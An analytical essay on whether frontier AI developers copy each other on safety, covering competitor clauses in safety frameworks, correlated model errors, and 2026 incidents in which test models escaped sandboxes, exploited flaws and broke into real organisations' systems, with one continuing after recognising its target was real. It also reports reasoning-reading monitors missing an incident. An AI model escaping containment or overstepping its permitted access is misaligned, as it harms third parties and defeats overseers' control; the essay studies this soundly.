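Several AI companies have described in their published safety policies a dilemma similar to the one Charles Prince raised privately with the Treasury secretary. These companies are frontier AI developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The argument about peer comparison applies to them only if outsiders can't see the risks they run, judge them against one another instead, and forgive a failure more easily when rivals share it. There is good evidence that outsiders can't see the risks and fair evidence that they compare developers with rivals, but hardly any on whether they forgive shared failures.

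### What outsiders can see

A developer has to impress investors, customers, governments and the researchers it wants to hire. All of them can judge its ability more easily than a client can judge a fund manager's, because testers run rival models on the same public tests and customers can try several models on their own work. In Scharfstein and Stein's model of herding, the market has to infer a manager's ability from the manager's choice and one outcome. People who can measure ability directly have less need to infer it, so a developer has less to gain from copying a rival just to look able.

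Risk is much harder to see, even from inside the company. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger protections before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic explained that tests for dangerous capabilities are inherently difficult and take longer as a model gets closer to the threshold for stronger protections.

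Outsiders mostly depend on what the developer chooses to publish. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a February 2026 update to Google's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that people had been using an unannounced model in the meantime.

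A developer's own safety rules can also give it a reason not to look closely for dangerous capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, said the original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting to a dangerous capability could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors kept building, so its position was a little like that of the mortgage banker who had no reason to read the loan files. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

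### Rivals as the yardstick

Investors seem to compare developers with each other. OpenAI's revenue rose 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, to $6.7 billion, a rate that would nearly double it in a year. Investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster, according to *OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The growth in OpenAI's operating loss, from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, gave them another reason to be unhappy.

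Governments compare countries as well as companies. In September 2026 President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes" because, he said, America was leading China by a lot (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But a government can also judge a model without comparing it with a rival's. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered, on national security grounds, the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release.

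Public rankings make it easy for everyone else to compare developers. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis placed Google's new model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Another Google model had taken first place on the same index three weeks earlier. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single scale, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. These rankings measure what models can do, so a developer that spends a month on a precaution gains no points for it and may drop a place or two while it waits.

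The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks developers on safety instead. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to early June. Anthropic came top with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers graded against absolute standards, and the best grade for existential safety (preparation for the most extreme risks) was a D+. Someone who looks only at the ranking will conclude that Anthropic is doing well. Peer comparison tends to hide the conclusion the grades support, which is that no company is doing well. It is unclear whether the grades influence anyone who pays these companies.

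### How developers differ from fund managers

A fund manager may have hundreds of peers, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. This makes comparison less accurate, because the average of a few results still contains a lot of luck. If each rival's luck is independent and equally variable, averaging three rivals' results leaves about 58% of the variation that luck causes in a single result, while averaging a hundred leaves 10%. With so few competitors, each developer also knows that its own decisions will affect what the others do.

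The prize for leading is much larger than a fund manager's bonus, since the winner might dominate an enormous market. As in any tournament, this gives developers who are behind a reason to gamble. They can do so without changing their approach, by training their models in much the same way as their rivals but spending more on computing power.

Some of the people in charge are also very hard to dismiss. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Sam Altman was back at OpenAI within five days of the board dismissing him in November 2023. Fear of dismissal, which gave young fund managers a reason to conform, can't explain much of what Zuckerberg does, although he could still lose customers, staff and investors' confidence.

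Finally, blame sharing could affect how a developer handles smaller failures, such as an AI system that hacks a company or gives dangerous medical advice, but it is a poor explanation for why anyone would accept a risk of human extinction. Anthropic's policy covers "existential threats", and after a disaster of that kind there might be nobody left to assign blame. A person who cared only about reputation might therefore ignore that risk, but most people also want to stay alive, so a founder has a stronger reason for caution than a fund manager investing clients' money.

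### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Most large developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards those capabilities require. Some frameworks include a competitor clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen published frameworks referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models, according to GovAI's brief.

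| Developer | How other developers' models mattered, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. |
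| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | It counted a model's risk as critical only if a specified disaster would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It asked whether a model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools. |

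Only Anthropic and OpenAI had full competitor clauses, and Google DeepMind had a narrower one about security. The other three companies measured a model's danger against what was already available, which might include rivals' models. Amazon's example is internet search, and its text doesn't mention competitors.

The idea spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their versions in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

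A shared deadline probably explains much of the timing, which might otherwise look like copying. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline under that promise, which puts the deadline in February. The deadline doesn't explain why so many companies chose to measure risk in a similar way, though they may all have found the reasoning persuasive.

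### The case for the clauses and the objections

The reasoning concerns marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to a baseline. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one company's model, another company may achieve little by making its model refuse. Anthropic wrote that the increase in risk from lowering its safeguards would be "small" in such a case. OpenAI wrote that the rival's action would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve, and that it would lower them only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

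Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, and add that companies may also worry about the cost of being stricter than their competitors, although no framework gives that as a reason. They doubt that companies can apply this reasoning reliably. A company would have to establish that its rival's model was as capable as its own and less well protected. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a finished model may not notice all of them. Developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Competitive pressure could also bias the assessment, since the company will save money if it concludes that its rival is careless.

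Even an accurate assessment would not be enough, because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot without a certain safeguard seriously harms one user in a million, and two companies have 100 million users each. If one company drops the safeguard, its chatbot harms about 100 people. If the second company follows, it doubles the total to about 200, even though its rival had already released an equally dangerous product.

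The companies' reasoning applies better to deliberate misuse, but only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. Two models with different strengths could be more useful to a terrorist than either alone. The reasoning is weakest for models that might escape human control. If one such model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second could roughly double that chance, and escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

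Competitor clauses could also erode standards across the industry. If one developer is careless, the others might all lower their safeguards in response, and standards would fall suddenly. Standards might also slip gradually. If six companies in turn each add 5% to the total risk and consider the increase small, the total ends up 34% higher. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow the decline, but OpenAI can keep that promise by being only slightly better than the worst developer.

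### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons.

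The 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also reverses the old competitor clause, under which rivals' carelessness released Anthropic from a strict rule. A strict rule now applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clear evidence that they are far behind. The new rules cover models that could replace Anthropic's own research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

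| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | May 2025 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| One has a similar model and weaker safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Follows its own plan |
| It can't tell how good their safeguards are | Full safeguards or a pause | Follows its own plan |
| All those with similar models have strong safeguards | Full safeguards or a pause | Matches or exceeds them, and delays if necessary |
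| None will soon have a similar model | Full safeguards or a pause | Shows that catastrophic risk is contained, and delays if necessary |

The second row may be the most important, because rivals' safeguards are hard to verify. Under the old policy, Anthropic remained bound by its strict rule when it lacked information, but now it is free of the stricter commitments in that case. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether those commitments apply. Its plan still includes substantial safeguards, and the company says it would strongly consider pausing even where no rule requires it.

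Anthropic argues that a careful developer that stops alone may leave the world less safe, because careless developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It therefore recommends measures for the whole industry that it won't promise to take alone. Prince was in a similar position when he went to the Treasury secretary. A company in this position may act against its own view of what would be best for everyone even if it isn't worried about its reputation.

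OpenAI has been slower to change its text. In May 2026 it published a separate document for legal compliance but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August it began to rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), though OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to a new model on 1 September. Google DeepMind had already removed a line in September 2025 that made its adoption of safeguards depend on whether others adopted them, but it kept the provision on security. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own, and that some of them cited competitors.

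### Marginal risk is not blame sharing

A competitor clause explicitly compares a developer with its peers, but it doesn't show that developers expect to share blame. A developer could include one because it cares about marginal risk, meaning how much harm its decision would add, rather than how bad the decision would look. Even a developer that nobody was watching could conclude that its safeguard no longer prevented any harm.

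The two motives lead to different decisions when harm grows with the number of users. In the chatbot example, a company that cared about marginal risk would keep the safeguard after its rival dropped it, because removing it would harm another 100 people. A company that cared only about avoiding blame might remove it, because it could point out that its rival had done the same. If developers followed each other in dropping safeguards of this kind, concern about marginal risk would not explain it, but a wish to save money might.

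A clause written for one purpose could also serve the other. After an accident, a company that had said in advance that it would respond to a rival's weaker safeguards would have an excuse. That excuse might fail in court. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, yet some courts would hold all the owners liable. A company that had recognised a danger and then removed its safeguard would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

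The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also did not excuse developers for weakening their promises just because others had done the same. They complained of a "moving goalpost" and thought the weakened promises had undermined safety frameworks across the board. But they were experts asked to apply absolute standards. Investors and customers may be more forgiving, or may not care.

The claim that AI developers copy one another to protect their reputations is an analogy with finance and so far has no direct evidence. None of the tests of reputational herding described earlier involved AI developers, and GovAI and the Future of Life Institute didn't test for it either. A proper test would compare what happens to developers after failures they suffered alone with what happens after similar failures they shared with rivals. Several developers' models broke into outside systems during tests in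 2026, so it might be possible to check whether the later disclosures hurt the companies' sales or fundraising less than the earlier ones did.

### The fear of investing too little

Executives' remarks about spending are sometimes closer to what the theory predicts. On Alphabet's July 2024 earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said the risk of underinvesting in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg the same month that there was a meaningful chance many companies were building too much. He said they were all being rational, though, because a company that fell behind would be badly placed for the most important technology of the next decade or more.

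Someone with no reputation at stake could reach the same conclusion. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI disappoints and a company that built too many data centres wastes $100 billion, and a 40% chance that AI succeeds and a company that built too few misses out on $300 billion. Building too much then has an expected cost of $60 billion, and building too little $120 billion. Pichai gave this kind of explanation when he said that Alphabet could use the infrastructure for other things if it built too much.

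Zuckerberg's reason depends more on his rivals, since falling behind matters only if somebody else gets ahead, but that is how competitors in a tournament reason. He also has little reason to fear dismissal, yet Meta has spent as heavily as companies whose chief executives are easier to replace, which counts against career concerns as the main explanation. An informational cascade is harder to rule out. Each company's spending suggests to the others that the company has seen something promising, and they could all be relying on the same few early results. But they have all seen models improve as developers used more computing power, so they might have made similar decisions without watching one another.

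Blame sharing could still make the decision easier. If investors forgive a chief executive for wasting $100 billion when every competitor did the same, overinvesting hurts the executive less than it hurts the company. Neither remark mentions this motive, but an executive who had it would be unlikely to tell investors.

### Developers that slowed down alone

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its most advanced training, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and lasted two weeks for the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Altman said new models were still coming soon but that later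 ones would be delayed. According to Liu, OpenAI also introduced monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that experimental models had exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI developed, Condon reported.

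These pauses count against the view that developers never move alone. In July the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause, but only if companies in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Within weeks OpenAI paused without any such agreement, while its investors wanted it to catch up with Anthropic.

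However, the pauses were short and followed OpenAI's own failures. A company whose models have just attacked somebody else's systems already stands out, and pausing publicly may repair its reputation. Some online commenters suspected that the August pause was marketing or a cover for a disappointing training run, and outsiders couldn't easily check. The pauses are therefore evidence against simple copying, but OpenAI may still have cared how it looked.

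Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which lowered the model's score on a public hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). A company that cared only about its place in the rankings would not have accepted the lower score. But Moonshot gave up fairly little, since the model still scored far above its predecessor's 33% and few ordinary customers choose a model for its hacking skills.

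### Copying precautions

Copying can also spread safeguards. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had proposed the idea, and by December 2025 it counted twelve companies with a framework. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions for halting development, the most expensive commitment. Copying may not fully explain the spread, because the promise made in Seoul gave companies a reason to publish a framework whatever their rivals did.

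In its current policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could introduce it at similar cost, but does not promise to delay a model to do so. Developers have also moved towards similar ways of arguing for safety. Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for a strong argument that risk is contained, rather than a fixed list of controls. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured arguments about risk before continuing advanced training runs. OpenAI presented this as a practice borrowed from other safety-critical industries, so it may have drawn on the same source as Anthropic rather than copying Anthropic.

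The clearest recent example involves outside evaluators. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who would work inside the company. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic to avoid looking less open. But both companies had been under pressure since the summer's incidents, and an agreement with four organisations probably takes more than a month to arrange. METR was also involved in both schemes and could have carried the idea from one company to the other without either copying its rival.

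## Whether AI developers' failures would happen together

Anthropic and OpenAI both now work with METR, and they share much else, including the general design of their models and much of their training text. A joint disaster would also require them to share a hidden risk. Researchers have compared the mistakes that different companies' models make, and in 2026 models from several developers broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. This evidence concerns failures far smaller than a disaster, but it gives some idea of whether larger ones would happen together.

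### Models that give the same wrong answers

A teacher may suspect that two students studied together if they keep giving the same wrong answers, but not if they only share right ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared wrong answers among large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public ranking hosted by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Helm, a ranking run at Stanford. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

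When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options, and when two models both got one wrong, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than random choice would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

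Two models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong than other pairs did, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy made the biggest difference. Two models of average accuracy from different companies agreed on about 60% of their joint errors, but if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on about 74%. The study covers only models from 2025 or earlier, but if the pattern still holds, the most advanced models will tend to share more of their remaining mistakes than weaker models do.

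Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the models ranked them, about 20% got none. Each employer rejects three-quarters of applicants in both cases, and only the overlap changes, as in the earlier arithmetic of joint failure. But some of the applicants whom everyone rejected may have been unsuitable, in which case the models were right to agree.

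### How much agreement is too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that findings like these depend on what the analyst would expect from independent models. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper, so he is partly re-examining his own result.

Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so they should get the same result on 58% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 45% right. Both models still average 70%. If their errors are unrelated within each half, they get the same result on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. An analyst who ignored difficulty would report 12.5 points of excess agreement, all of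 it caused by the mix of easy and hard questions.

Agreement on wrong answers can mislead in the same way, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a mistaken model picks one wrong answer 75% of the time and each of two others 12.5% of the time, two unconnected models that are both wrong will give the same answer 59% of the time, which is almost exactly the Helm average.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question and the appeal of each answer, much of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. OpenAI's models alone hardly seemed correlated, although they probably have similar designs and training. The correlation reappeared as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models.

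This happens because the method estimates how hard a question is from how the models do on it. If every model in the sample misses a question because they all learned the same mistake, the method classifies the question as hard and does not flag the shared error. The low figure for Helm could therefore mean that the models are independent, or that they are too alike for the data to reveal it. In the Hugging Face ranking, which includes a wider variety of models, Jo and colleagues found clusters that seemed to reflect who had made the models and how. They concluded that some of the similarity there is real. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

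I think this criticism matters less than it first appears to for the question of joint failure. If every model gets a case wrong, so will every company that relies on one, whether because the models share a design or because the case is hard. The cause matters more for the remedy, because a wider variety of models would help with failures caused by shared designs but might do little about cases that are hard for all of them.

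### Forecasts that miss together

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well out of date) to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. Averaging three forecasts with errors that closely correlated reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors are uncorrelated. Spiro concluded that the three models were in effect a single oracle with some noise.

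The figure overstates how similar the models' forecasts are, because each model's error depends on the same outcome. Suppose two people independently choose their forecasts at random between 0 and 1, for events that happen half the time. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each person's error and the random forecast contributes about 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 ÷ 0.333, or 0.75. That is almost as high as the correlation between the three models' errors, even though the two people's forecasts are unrelated.

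Spiro also cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is fair only if the human errors were measured in the same way on similar questions. Spiro found that the models tended to overestimate the same kinds of events that people had overestimated before ChatGPT existed. This suggests that the models learned common human mistakes from their training text, which might be a source of their shared errors. The result rests on only five categories of question, so it could be due to chance.

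### From test questions to disasters

Models get test questions wrong often enough for researchers to study how much their errors overlap, but disastrous errors are much rarer. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something disastrous on any one question, researchers would have only a 13% chance of seeing it happen even once in 14,042 questions. They could therefore measure the overlap in ordinary errors very precisely and still know almost nothing about the overlap in disastrous ones.

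Tests also give every model the same question, whereas models in use encounter different situations at different times. Even if AI developers' models share a weakness, the developers would fail together only if a common trigger exposed it, such as an attack that works against all their models.

A wrong answer on a test depends only on the model, but a disaster also depends on what the model can access and whether anyone is monitoring it. Two developers with nearly identical models could therefore run very different risks if only one monitored its model. Developers could also fail together despite having quite different models if they relied on the same faulty safeguard.

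### A fault at one testing company

Several developers did rely on the same faulty safeguard in 2026. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could carry out cyberattacks, usually with its normal protections switched off to see what it can do. The model typically has to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional company's computer systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all ran some of these tests with Irregular, an outside testing company. Irregular had accidentally left an internet connection open, and models from all four developers used it to enter the systems of real organisations.

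Two other cases did not involve Irregular. The best known is OpenAI's first incident, in which its models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes this from the configuration errors at Anthropic and Meta. In the other case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains.

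| Incident | How the model reached the internet | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | They exploited an unknown software flaw | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models, four incidents | Error in an outside partner's tests | 30 July for three, September for the fourth |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 in a British government test | The testers allowed it | 4 August |
| Another OpenAI model | Error in Irregular's tests | By early August |
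| Meta's model | Error in Irregular's tests | 5 August |
| Google's model, three incidents | Error in Irregular's tests | 18 September |

The danger went unnoticed for months. Google's three incidents took place in May and Anthropic's earliest known incident in January, but Anthropic found its first cases only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after reading about OpenAI's escape. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had not noticed anything either. These incidents show how several developers can share a hidden fault, but because the reported harm was limited, they don't show how a disaster would unfold.

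### Imitation, a shared supplier or new abilities

The best-supported explanation for why four developers had the same problem is that they shared a supplier, Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told Axios that Google's incidents involved the same security issues as the other developers' cases (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a model that attacked a real organisation because the organisation had the same name as Irregular's fictional target.

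A problem at a shared supplier should affect only that supplier's customers. This would be easy to check if Irregular listed the affected clients, but it declined to say whether there were any others, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The Hugging Face and British cases show that a model could reach outside systems without a mistake by Irregular.

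The models' growing abilities probably contributed too, because an open connection does little harm if a model cannot use it. A person familiar with Meta's case told CNN that models were becoming much more capable and tests more complex, which left room for mistakes (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Anthropic had run cyberattack tests since February 2025, and the earliest incident it has found dates from January 2026. This fits the idea that models had only recently become able to do such things, although the faulty set-up may not have existed earlier. Most of the break-ins used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. The models' persistence seems newer, since Anthropic's models worked on these tasks for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

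The models did not all behave the same way once they were online. Google's stopped when they recognised that they had entered real companies' systems. One of Anthropic's also stopped, but an older one recognised that its target was real and carried on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) simulated the company's most serious incident and found that the model responsible was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Developers with the same open connection could therefore have run quite different risks.

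There is less evidence for imitation. Nobody has shown that a developer hired Irregular because its rivals had, or against its own judgement. There may be few companies able to do the work. A developer might also have reasoned that a tester good enough for its competitors was good enough for it, which would be closer to an informational cascade. Concern for their reputations could also lead managers to hire the usual supplier, because they would then have an excuse if something went wrong.

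Each side may also have relied on the other to check the set-up. A source told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Anthropic said that it and Irregular could both have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests as they ran.

### Whether the developers shared the blame

Meta came close to claiming shared blame. Its spokesperson attributed the breach to Irregular's error and said that the model had acted "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances with other companies", as Gold reported. Irregular went further, arguing that the publicly known cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. The computer scientist Alan Woodward objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single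 incident". Counting all the break-ins as one accident would make each developer's part look smaller.

Anthropic did roughly the opposite. In July it listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's, noting for example that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited a new flaw to escape. A company that expected to be forgiven because others had failed too would have had less reason to stress the differences. Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes as though it alone were responsible. At first it did describe the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it backed away from this in September after concluding that its models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

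The disclosures came in a cluster, as the New England banks' admissions of bad loans did. But Irregular said that all the relevant developers had been told by late July, so they may have disclosed at similar times because they found out at similar times. The Information broke the story about Meta, and the Wall Street Journal broke the one about Google, so neither company was first to make its news public. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had thought that its incidents did not require public disclosure. If Google had believed it was safest to disclose when others did, it would have had good reason to do so in August.

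Regulators do not seem to be treating the developers alike. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Meta and Google had similar incidents but are not the subject of these planned investigations. Perhaps the Commission is more lenient towards companies that failed after others had, as blame sharing would predict. It may also consider OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases more serious, since OpenAI's models escaped by themselves and Anthropic has reported more incidents than Meta or Google. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if the developers had caused equal harm.

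### Leaving AI research to AI systems

A more serious shared risk could arise as developers hand AI research, including safety research, to their own models. A model that helps build or check its successor might pass on a flaw that nobody notices for a long time. Anthropic takes this prospect seriously enough to have special rules for models that could replace its research staff.

Anthropic's investigation of the 2026 incidents gives one indication of how much work it already delegates to Claude. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, which record what its models wrote and did. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours, or a year's work for more than 750 people. A company that insisted on human review would have published its findings much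 later or checked far fewer transcripts.

AI developers face the same pressure when they build models. Suppose that delegating research lets a company work 20% faster but carries a 1% chance each year of introducing a serious hidden flaw. A company that holds back will need three years to do what its rivals do in two and a half, and each rival has a 97% chance of getting through those three years without such a flaw. To customers and investors, the company that held back would look slow next to its rivals. It would be in the position of a fund manager who avoids a profitable tail risk while everyone else takes it.

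Whether the rivals' flaws would appear together depends partly on how the rivals check their work. If two models check for flaws, each misses 5% of them, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given flaw 0.25% of the time. If they miss the same flaws, the second check adds nothing and both will miss 5% of flaws. Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used one model to grade others on the test questions. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

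Anthropic's investigation also shows how automated checks can fail. Its first search, delegated to an AI agent, missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. Anthropic later found that new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The larger search found all four incidents again and nothing else as serious, so delegated checking worked fairly well once Anthropic had widened it.

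Outsiders can't easily tell how large this shared risk is, because they would need to know how much of each developer's research its models do, how much of that work people check properly, and whether different companies' models miss the same flaws. The figures for one investigation at one company do not settle any of this. The studies of test questions give some reason to worry about shared blind spots, but finding a subtle flaw in a research project is very different from answering a multiple-choice question.

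### The case for similarity

Some people think it is fortunate that developers build such similar systems, because sharing a risk lowers the chance that at least one of them fails. In the earlier example of five firms, that chance was 9.6% with separate risks but only 2% with a shared one. The argument is strongest for a disaster so bad that it makes no difference whether one developer causes it or several do. When a bank fails, the surviving banks can take over its customers, but there may be no equivalent for an AI system that has escaped human control worldwide.

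The calculation assumes that each developer's own risk stays the same when it copies the others. If copying led all five to adopt a method with a 10% risk, similarity would no longer be an advantage. Similarity would also be a disadvantage in less extreme disasters where the developers that had not failed could help limit the damage, for example by using their own models to repair systems that a rival's model had attacked.

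Similar systems are also easier to study. Safety researchers can concentrate on one general kind of model, and what they learn about one company's model may apply to the others. If every developer used a different design, researchers would have to start again with each one, and they might worry more about a developer working in secret on something unusual than about a larger one using familiar methods.

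The incidents of 2026 offer some support for this view. OpenAI disclosed its escape on 21 July. Anthropic began to review its own tests two days later, found three incidents by the following day, and then encouraged other developers to do the same review. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, so a single change protected all its clients. But those clients had been exposed to the same error because they shared a supplier.

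A common fix also requires an early failure small enough to recover from, and someone willing to report it. OpenAI's report led Anthropic to look for its own incidents within days. Google's three incidents happened two months before that report, but the public did not hear about them until September.

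## What can weaken the incentive to copy

Small failures do not always reveal a shared risk before it causes a disaster. Since the 2008 crisis, financial regulators have tried to weaken the incentives that lead firms to take the same risks, mostly by changing how banks pay their staff.

### Making managers wait for their money

In his Jackson Hole speech, Rajan suggested that top investment managers put perhaps 10% of their pay into the assets they manage and leave it there until a year after they quit. A manager could then no longer collect rewards in the good years and leave with the money before the loss came. The stake would also grow fastest in a boom, when pay is highest.

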